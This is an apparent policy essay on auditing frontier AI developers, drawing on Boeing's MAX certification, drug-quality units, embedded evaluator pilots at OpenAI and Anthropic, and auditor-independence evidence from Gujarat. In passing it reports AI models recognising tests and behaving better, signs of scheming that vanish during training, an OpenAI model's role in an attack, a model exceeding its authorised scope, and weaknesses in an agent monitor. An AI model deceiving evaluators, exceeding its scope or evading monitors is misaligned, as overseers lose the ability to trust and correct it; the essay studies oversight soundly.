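Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires the FAA to approve the representatives a manufacturer chooses, and it prohibits supervisors from interfering with their work. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that, like MCAS, can operate critical controls without a pilot's command. This disclosure duty matters because the representatives who knew about the simulator test had broken no rule by not reporting it.

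In 2021 Boeing also moved the administration of its representatives away from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise the representatives. The Act ordered an independent review, which appeared in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The panel read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and conducted more than 250 interviews. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

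The panel concluded that the new structure had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for interference and retaliation. Managers could still punish a representative through pay, or by ranking them badly when deciding whom to lay off. Some representatives said their bosses had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns. Some had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, so the reform had changed little for them in practice.

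Boeing couldn't give the panel any figures showing whether its reforms to the programme worked. Executives had only a weak financial reason to find out, since product safety accounted for about 4% of their annual bonus award for 2022.

Separation also made some engineers hesitate to discuss a design with the representatives, because a heated conversation could look like interference. The panel recommended making clear that representatives could advise their colleagues without giving up their independence. It also found that experienced representatives were leaving faster than Boeing could replace them. Some FAA employees said that their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's representatives, without consulting either.

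In September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations (*Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, 2024), 44 of which were for Boeing alone. So three years after Boeing changed its reporting lines, most of the remaining work still fell to Boeing. An AI company that announces a new reporting structure may also need years to make it work.

### Drug makers' quality units

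US drug manufacturing has a clearer rule about who can reject a product. Under section 211.22 of the federal drug regulations, every manufacturer must have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. The unit also reviews production records and makes sure that any errors have been fully investigated. The production team can't release a batch without the unit's approval, so if the unit makes no decision, the drugs stay in the warehouse. The unit is still part of the company, and government inspectors regularly find that such units have failed to do their job. But the company can't lawfully treat a rejection as advice, which makes this a better model for an AI review gate than a safety group that only makes recommendations.

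### What carries over to AI companies

The lessons about pay and careers apply most easily to AI companies, because they don't depend on the technology. Boeing's experience suggests that a year after an AI company changes its reviewers' reporting lines, it should ask them who actually decides their pay and promotion.

AI companies lack the settled standards that drug makers have. A drug maker's quality unit can check a batch against a written specification, but a reviewer deciding whether an AI agent is safe enough to change a company's servers has to rely much more on judgement. This makes the reviewer's refusal easier to dismiss as one person's opinion, unless the company has stated beforehand what evidence it requires.

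However, settled standards can discourage people from looking for problems the standards don't cover. After the Lion Air crash, an unfinished FAA review found that Boeing's handling of MCAS had complied with the regulations. AI reviewers should therefore have to report anything that could change the decision, whether or not it breaks a rule. Under that duty, Boeing's representatives would have had to report the ten-second simulator result to the FAA.

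AI companies also work much faster than aircraft manufacturers. Boeing had a chief engineer on the MAX by August 2011, and the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. An AI company may update several models in a month, so reviewers have less time to investigate and rivals have more chances to get ahead during a delay. But an AI company can withdraw a faulty model quickly, which makes a limited trial safer than it would be for an aircraft, unless the first failure is catastrophic.

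Boeing had years to pass on the simulator result, so more time alone wouldn't have prevented the MAX crashes. The representatives lacked an easy way to reach someone outside the company who could act on the result. At an AI company, that person might be a board member or an outside auditor until a regulator has the staff and legal powers to do the job.

The FAA could refuse certification and had far more experience than any AI regulator, but it had too few engineers. In February 2017, a month before it certified the MAX, unions representing its staff objected to plans to shift effort from checking designs before approval to auditing them afterwards, warning that late audits were unlikely to find unsafe features. A small AI regulator would face the same choice. It would probably do better to examine a few new and dangerous capabilities before release than to sample hundreds of routine approvals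 later.

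## Running a third-party audit at a phase transition

Boeing's representatives knew about the ten-second simulator result for years, but the FAA didn't know to ask for it. A third-party auditor's job is to ask for such results. At the hypothetical company, the coding agent can't start changing servers until the risk officer has read an outside auditor's report. Whether the officer should trust that report depends largely on what the company and the auditor agree before testing begins.

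### The steps of an audit

The company and the auditor start by writing down claims specific enough to test. For example, an auditor can test whether this version of the agent, with these permissions, changes only the servers named in its task, and whether staff learn of any exception within ten minutes, whereas "our agent is safe" is too vague to test.

*Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, lists four claims a developer should be able to make: that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers, that strong tests bring out no tendency to do so, that the model has never tried it during internal deployment, and that the company would detect any reasoning by the model about it. Each claim needs different evidence, so a company could support three of them but not the fourth.

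A company that writes the claims alone will probably choose ones it can pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to choose their own measures and to compare the company's practices with its published policies, the law and industry best practice. For the coding agent, the auditor might add a claim the company left out, such as that the agent can't grant itself further permissions.

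Next, they agree on access. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) divide access into infrastructure, staff and documents. They expect most audits to need all three, because each can contradict the others. A written policy may require a person to read every alert, the logs may show that most went unread, and the engineer on duty may be able to explain why. If the auditor later asks for something the agreement didn't cover, Charnock and colleagues think the company should provide it or give a specific reason for refusing.

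The company can insist on protections in return, such as requiring auditors to use company laptops and limiting what they take out of the building. Banks already have similar arrangements with the European Central Bank, whose inspectors work in a lockable office and have read-only access to the bank's systems. Auditors need protection too, mainly a promise that the company won't sue them for carrying out the agreed tests. Companies also worry, with some reason, about what auditors write down. After a data breach at Capital One, a US court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report.

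The length of an audit is hard to predict. In July and August 2026, METR, which evaluates advanced models, and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated how OpenAI's models had behaved during the Hugging Face attack. They planned two days at OpenAI's offices and needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to examine, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. They also couldn't question the model involved. An audit agreement should therefore say how the auditor can get more time, and the report should list the questions the auditor couldn't answer.

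The company can correct factual errors in the draft report. If the draft lists 40 servers that the agent can access and the true number is 14, the company can produce the record and the auditor should change the figure. If the company merely dislikes the word "inadequate", it can publish a reply. A deadline of perhaps ten working days would stop the company from using corrections to delay the report.

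Companies may also want time to repair faults. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI included this in seven principles it published for outside assessors. If an attacker could use a security flaw, it makes sense to delay disclosing it in the public version of the audit report, but the people deciding whether the model goes ahead should hear about it immediately.

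The full report goes to the risk officer and the board, and the public can receive a version without the confidential details. Both versions should explain what the auditor examined, what the company refused to show, and how much confidence the conclusions deserve. Some agreements might contain an exit clause that lets the company block publication of the findings. Charnock and colleagues think such a clause could persuade reluctant companies to take part but would also let them hide bad results. At a review gate, the risk officer should see the findings even if the company blocks publication.

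Finally, the auditor states what would make the audit's conclusion lapse. Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want them to expire automatically when one of their main assumptions stops being true. The coding agent's audit might lapse if the company changes the model, adds a permission, weakens the monitoring or has a serious incident, and in any case after six months. The company would then have to go back to the auditor before relying on the audit again.

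### Auditing a company and testing a model

METR has done both kinds of work with OpenAI. In June 2026, it published a test of a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR remote access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version without the usual restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The results described what Sol could do, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

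For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, and shared confidential information about how staff used AI and how the company monitored it. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. The companies decided which confidential information METR could publish, but had no right to approve the report.

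A test of a model can miss what a company does with the model. Even a thorough test of GPT-4 would not have revealed Microsoft's unapproved trial in India. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole. They want audits across the industry to cover a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its software, and to include models that the company never releases.

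A company audit doesn't replace testing the model, because a company with excellent records and a well-run safety board could still have a model that helps people make weapons. At a phase transition, the auditor needs recent test results for the version in question and enough knowledge of the company to judge whether it will use the model as the tests assumed.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Their proposal is aimed at "frontier" developers, whose systems are no more than a year behind the best.

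| Level | What the auditor does | Recommendation in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mainly judges a particular system | A baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word, and looks at more of the company's risks together | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
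| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible, but leading companies should begin pilots |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible, with pilots to follow those for AAL-3 |

The levels differ most in how far the auditor has to trust the company. Suppose the coding agent's developers give the auditor 200 trial records and leave out the five worst. An AAL-1 auditor might never know. An AAL-2 auditor has a better chance, because they could ask to see the system that stores the records and notice the gap. An AAL-4 auditor would have to show that nobody had hidden anything important, which no one yet knows how to do at an AI company.

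When Brundage and colleagues published the scheme, they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, so the recommended baseline asked most companies only to match what the best were already doing. A company shouldn't present an AAL-1 result as proof that its internal controls work. For a permission as dangerous as changing servers, the risk officer should probably ask for AAL-2, since most of the danger lies in how the company supervises the agent.

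The scheme also helps readers who will never see the evidence. "An outside auditor approved the model" could describe a week of remote testing or six months of unrestricted access. Readers have a better idea of which it was if the audit's level is stated, but only if someone checks that auditors apply the levels consistently.

### Why Apollo Research thinks final tests come too late

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups examined abilities such as working alone for long periods, deceiving overseers and carrying out cyberattacks.

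Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external testing is too late if it waits until a model's public release. The worst harm may come while only the company's staff are using the model, for instance if it tampers with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't see from outside. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better.

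Some evidence supports the last point. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's written references to being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one part of its training. They also cite Apollo's warning that signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear from view. An evaluator who sees only the finished model would miss the increase, but one who has the checkpoints, the versions a company saves during training, could find when it began and ask what the company changed then.

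Apollo's best example is the Hugging Face attack. The model responsible was still in research, so there was no finished version to test. But this doesn't prove that an embedded evaluator would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's staff saw warnings in May and June and didn't stop the evaluation. An outside evaluator would have needed to see the same warnings, understand them better than the staff did, and reach somebody willing to halt the work.

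Apollo was also arguing for work it wanted to do. METR's testing at Anthropic is more persuasive because it uncovered weaknesses the company hadn't known about. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another within 24 hours. But Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's public report describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused.

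Tests of the finished model are still necessary because that is the version customers will use. These tests can also stop a release. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on staying within its authorised scope, according to Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*.

Embedded evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may start to share their views. The US nuclear regulator accepts this risk and keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant. Charnock and colleagues suggest moving evaluators between companies or having off-site colleagues review their findings. Moving evaluators often would waste some of the knowledge that makes embedding worthwhile, so off-site review is probably better while so few people are qualified.

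### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Under his proposal, the company could remove sensitive information from the team's reports, but not findings that merely made it look bad.

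Sam Altman followed on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

"Employee-like" access should let evaluators ask staff questions, look up documents and follow surprising results within the areas they are assessing without negotiating a new agreement, as ordinary employees usually can. It needn't cover everything, since employees don't have access to everything either.

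### OpenAI's November pilots

OpenAI's first embedded assessments under this pledge involve four organisations. OpenAI announced them on 16 November 2026, and they have quite different jobs.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. The team is to investigate the four claims about subversion across training, evaluations and internal deployment. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the first-stage access, which includes "selected" released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data and records from the monitoring systems. Apollo will publish two reports.

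Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has a shorter and narrower assignment. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's own alignment tests and judge how well they detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read raw chains of thought, safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI must approve each member of the team.

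METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints from the run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and that seems right. The work may make the models safer, but an audit needs to be read by someone outside the team that commissioned it.

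The limits on publication matter most for Apollo and Transluce. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from stray remarks and misunderstandings, but it also means that the public may never hear an employee's warning if no document supports it. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that affected its conclusions.

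Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is the most serious restriction in its terms, because internal deployment is the phase outsiders know least about. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will get the complete findings, but the public will have to trust the committee to act on them.

Charnock and colleagues published their recommendations for embedded assessments two months before the pilots, and Transluce has published enough of its terms to compare them with those recommendations.

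| | Recommended by Charnock and colleagues | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Requests for more access | The company agrees unless it has a specific reason not to | OpenAI decides, and Transluce reports what it refused |
| Public reports | Detailed, at least every three months | One final report, with nothing on internal-only models |
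| Redactions | Only sensitive information | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Escalation | A senior safety employee, then the board or another oversight body | OpenAI's contact, then executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly |

Transluce did best on escalation. It can go to a board committee if OpenAI's managers obstruct its work, while METR's employee at Anthropic apparently had no formal route to the board. But Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

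None of the pilots appears to be a complete AAL-2 audit. The evaluators will see more confidential information than most outside testers have, which is one part of AAL-2. But each group covers a limited subject, and none is responsible for judging OpenAI's risks as a whole.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

By early December, Apollo was complaining in public. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Researchers at the group Nightingale said this might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite conclusion. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called Apollo's claim a mischaracterisation.

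The public descriptions don't settle who is right. Apollo announced an assessment of "models", plural, from training to internal use. OpenAI promised access to "selected" models and checkpoints for the first stage, which could mean many or very few. Apollo and OpenAI could have avoided at least some of this disagreement by naming the models and training runs when they set the claims. If the scope is one part of one model's training, Apollo can't say whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion during internal deployment, which was one of the four questions.

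In September, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding evaluators in a company might achieve little if they lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo nevertheless accepted a pilot on terms that it said fell short of its own standard.

That decision is defensible. A first attempt lets both sides find out which security arrangements work, and evaluators who refuse any imperfect offer may get no access at all. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots for roughly this reason, saying that OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable investigations when nobody was forcing it to. But he also says the pilots don't fulfil Altman's pledge of 12 September. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge, so he suspects the company is backing away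 from it. Former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

There is a good case for starting small, since a company can reasonably keep its most valuable training methods from outsiders during a six-week trial. But calling the result employee-like access is hard to justify, because these evaluators depend on OpenAI's decision each time they want to look further. Apollo's complaint suggests how much that can hinder them. Their right to describe the restrictions is therefore very important. Without it, the public would probably have heard only that OpenAI had invited six experts in for four months.

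The follow-up with Transluce in early 2027 should show whether OpenAI is moving toward what Altman promised. If OpenAI allows broader access and the publication of at least some findings about internal models, the pilots will look like preparation for keeping that promise.

### Fitting an audit into a release calendar

If a company releases a major model every 110 days, a six-week audit, the length of Transluce's pilot, takes up 38% of the time between releases. A four-month audit like Apollo's would end about 12 days after the next model came out.

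OpenAI has recently moved faster than that. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* dates the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol to 9 July 2026, and Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, links to coverage of GPT-6 Astra from 3 September, 56 days later. A six-week audit would take up 75% of that gap, and a four-month audit would last more than twice as long as the gap. One interval doesn't establish a steady rate, and some companies are slowing down. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has put off its next frontier pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, until at least January 2027. Still, a company planning its audits around 110 days should expect to have less time.

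The company could delay each release until the audit is over. If it also pauses work on the next model, a six-week audit lengthens the release cycle from 110 days to 152 and cuts major releases from about 3.3 a year to 2.4. A four-month audit cuts them to 1.6.

In practice the company would keep working on its next model while it waited. It would release just as many models a year, each six weeks late, so the delay would hold it back much less than it first appears. But staff might be using each model throughout those six weeks, so the delay would reduce the risks of internal deployment only if it also applied to staff use. Anthropic has introduced a delay of this sort, a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model can be used for research.

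Delay also puts pressure on the auditor, because people at the company will know who is holding up the launch and may question whether the remaining tests are necessary.

**Continuous auditing** avoids most of the waiting. Evaluators already working inside the company can examine checkpoints during training, so much of their work is done by the time the model is finished. They may then need only about two weeks to confirm that their conclusions apply to the final version, which is 13% of a 110-day cycle or 25% of a 56-day one. Charnock and colleagues favour continuous assessment because companies change their internal systems so often, and they regard occasional reviews as a temporary substitute.

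Few organisations can do this work, so the time each audit team spends matters. If audits are long, keeping one team at the company all year takes less of that time than running separate audits. The hypothetical company has four transitions a year that require a full audit. If each audit took four months, as Apollo's pilot did, the four would take 16 months of a team's time, compared with 12 for a team that stayed all year. If each took six weeks, the total would be only 24 weeks, and separate audits would take less time.

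The third option is to **audit only selected transitions**, as the hypothetical company does. This causes fewer delays, and they matter less. If the auditor needs six weeks to examine the coding agent's access to servers, the agent can keep doing its old work, and customers may not notice.

The auditor usually hears about a transition from the company, so a major change that the company classes as a routine update will never trigger the audit. Random checks of the logged updates would help, particularly if the company didn't know which ones the auditor would choose. Giving the auditor direct access to the deployment records would also help.

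Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture in depth at regular intervals, review major changes when they happen, and use automated checks for anything that changes daily. A large integrated developer would probably need a small permanent audit team, joined by specialists for new base models and dangerous permissions. A smaller company with one or two releases a year could manage with separate audits and accept the delay.

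Some audits will run late. The model should then stay in its current phase, or go only to a limited group for which the auditor has finished the relevant tests. For example, the coding agent might be allowed to change ten test servers that no customer depends on while the auditor finishes examining what it would do with the others.

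## Choosing and paying the auditor

OpenAI chose the evaluators for its November pilots and will decide whether to invite them back. Arrangements like this can distort an audit even if everybody is honest.

### How an honest auditor becomes lenient

Suppose the auditor of the hypothetical company's coding agent finds that, in one trial, the agent changed a setting its task hadn't mentioned. The auditor could reasonably call this either a violation or a harmless side effect. If next year's contract depends on the company's goodwill, the auditor will probably find the harmless reading a little more convincing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors are psychologically unable to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

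Access to models matters as much as money to an auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need a developer's cooperation to test its future models, so they may feel pressure to soften their criticism. Even a charity that charges nothing can feel this pressure.

A company can also get a lenient audit without pressuring an auditor. For example, three honest auditors might accept at most one, three and six unauthorised changes in 200 trials, respectively. If the company's agent made four, the first two would fail it, but the company could hire the third. Other auditors may then notice that more lenient firms get the work.

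Evaluators may also hope to work for the company or sell their business to it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist evaluation groups, including government ones, employed only a few hundred people to work on frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. Developers are among the few other employers that need the same skills, and many experts already own shares in these companies.

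Credit ratings provide some evidence that this dependence matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence about changing these incentives comes from Gujarat, India, where Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had needed to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions three times a year.

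The rules already contained some familiar safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed a false report. But plants chose and paid their own auditors. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

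The researchers took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and put a random half of them under a new system:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

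Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant meeting the limit. The new system cut that share to about 5%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants in the new system. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

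The plants also cut their pollution, by 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This matches how the regulator used its powers, since it ordered a power cut or warned of closure in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a plant had reason to expect a penalty.

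Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software so that officials couldn't choose the auditors.

### What AI companies can borrow from Gujarat

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so nobody can say how much each part contributed. Auditors' reports improved in the first year, before there was any accuracy bonus. They reported higher pollution as soon as the bonus began, which suggests that it also helped. Higher pay probably did little by itself, since an auditor could have taken the extra money and kept inventing readings. It is safest to credit the combination, because auditors no longer risked losing a client by telling the truth and might get caught if they didn't.

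Bad auditors are harder to catch in AI than in pollution control. A second team can measure the dust from a chimney again ten days later, but no comparable measurement shows whether a coding agent is safe. Two competent auditors may disagree, the company may have updated the agent between audits, and the agent may behave better if it recognises a test. Paying auditors a bonus for accuracy could do harm, because it would reward them for agreeing with whoever checks their work and discourage them from reporting anything unexpected.

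Some parts of an AI audit can still be checked. Suppose an auditor grades 200 recorded trials and wrongly passes five. A second team that regrades 40 of the trials, chosen at random, has about a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one of the five. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal for testing a monitor by secretly changing something and seeing whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a public body could give auditors a model that it had deliberately trained to misbehave. An auditor who missed the planted fault would need to explain why, though one who found it might still miss an unfamiliar fault.

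Random assignment also requires enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but AI has only a handful of specialist groups, so a random draw could send experts on deception to assess bioweapons risks. Auditors would also need months to learn a company's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than a year in complex settings. A sensible scheme for AI might choose at random from a shortlist of qualified teams and keep the chosen team for three years.

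### Who could pay instead

Having the company pay is the simplest option. It needs no new law, and the company that creates the risk bears the cost. The contract can forbid any payment that depends on the result, but Brundage and colleagues warn that this isn't enough, because the auditor may still want to be hired again. To protect the auditor's independence, the company could have its board choose the auditor, sign a contract for several years and give up the right to cancel it over an unwelcome finding.

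A paid auditor that writes a critical report can lose its income from that client. Transluce is doing its pilot at OpenAI unpaid, so it doesn't face that pressure, but it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the fuller assessment intended for early 2027. Someone else also has to cover Transluce's costs, although OpenAI could easily afford them.

Charitable funding can bring conflicts of its own. AVERI, the institute Brundage founded to promote AI audits, has taken donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). Brundage says these donors want more accountability, which is plausible, but some may also own shares in the companies.

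Developers could instead pay into a pooled fund that hires the auditors. A company that disliked a report could no longer punish its auditor by withholding the next fee. The levy could be small, such as 0.1% of spending on AI development. A company that spent $10 billion over three years would then owe about $3.3 million a year, and five such companies would provide nearly $17 million a year. The main danger is that whoever runs the fund gains influence over every auditor. If the industry ran the fund, it might favour agreeable auditors, just as a single company would. A voluntary fund would also struggle if one large developer refused to join.

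A pooled fund doesn't stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor if they still choose their own, so a public body could make the choice, as in Gujarat. But a company might then have to show its most valuable secrets to people it considers careless or incompetent. It could be allowed to object on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest or poor security, but not to name the replacement. The public body would also need enough expertise to assign suitable auditors.

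Government could also employ the auditors directly. These auditors would have no client to lose, and they could see classified information about weapons that a private firm couldn't. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, so this is feasible at some scale. But governments find it hard to match AI companies' salaries, and officials may want jobs at those companies later. Officials can also come under political pressure, as the FAA's experts did from their own managers. In Gujarat, a court introduced private audits because government inspections seemed to be failing.

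Finally, government could require developers to buy liability insurance. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026), also published by the Institute for Law & AI, argues for this because insurers would be risking their own capital on their assessments. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would have to pay if it had underestimated the risk.

This is an advantage over an auditor who loses only a client, but it is weakest for the largest harms. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require catastrophe bonds, for which investors put up money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster occurs. That would bring in more capital, but the investors' losses would still have a limit.

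Insurers also don't yet have the information they need. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. To get the missing information, an AI insurer would probably have to commission audits itself, so insurance would mainly change who hires the auditor.

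A compulsory fund is probably the most promising arrangement for the next few years. A public body would assign auditors from a shortlist and pay a second team to repeat part of their work. Insurance could be added as insurers learn to price the risk.

### Rules for the auditors themselves

Some auditors will have personal ties to the companies they examine, whoever pays them. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. They also want public registers of financial ties, limits on selling consultancy to audit clients, and lead auditors who do not directly own shares in the company.

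Strict versions of these rules could exclude many of the people who understand the technology. Brundage and colleagues suggest that someone who has recently left a developer could do a narrow technical job on an audit that someone else leads. That seems a fair compromise if the audit report discloses the arrangement.

Rules about depending on one client are also hard to copy from finance, where the threshold for concern is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An AI auditor with five clients paying equal fees would get 20% from each, above either threshold. A higher threshold may be unavoidable until there are more clients or more sources of money.

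Somebody also has to check the auditors' work. After accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit body for AI, which would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that current approaches to audit standards can be actively harmful. A weak standard could, for example, let a poor audit pass for a good one.

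### The case for licensed private verifiers

Several recent laws and bills rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to certify or audit AI developers. The government sets the safety outcomes, and competing IVOs work out how to test for them.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed this idea as "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Dean Ball, a policy writer, compares his version to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom has turned the idea into model legislation. As Weil summarises their reasoning, legislators understand AI less well than companies do, and any rules they write will soon be out of date. Private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve their methods. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says the verifiers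 should be "accountable for real-world outcomes".

Weil objects that under most of these schemes the developer would choose and pay its IVO. IVOs competing for business would try to offer what developers want, and a developer may want a quick certificate more than a thorough examination. Under Gujarat's old system, certified auditors competed for business, and plants could buy a report for less than it cost to take the measurements.

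Government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but this safeguard depends on officials who can recognise a bad audit. That requires some of the expertise that the IVO model was supposed to make unnecessary. Gujarat's regulator had the same power, but its reviews of audit reports were mostly a formality because it assumed the reports were inaccurate.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. In September it was still before the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan (2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

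The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed IVO. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The IVO would assess each company's precautions against catastrophic risks, including those from internal deployment, and report at least every six months. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law, so methods can change as models change.

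Several terms would make it easier for an IVO to report bad news. It would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, giving the developer less chance to negotiate over the wording, and it would have to describe any limits on its access. The department could order another assessment to reproduce the findings, much like Gujarat's repeat measurements. The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

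But the developer would still choose the IVO. The bill has a separate annual audit of whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks, and it explicitly bans payments for that audit that depend on the result. It leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Commerce Department.

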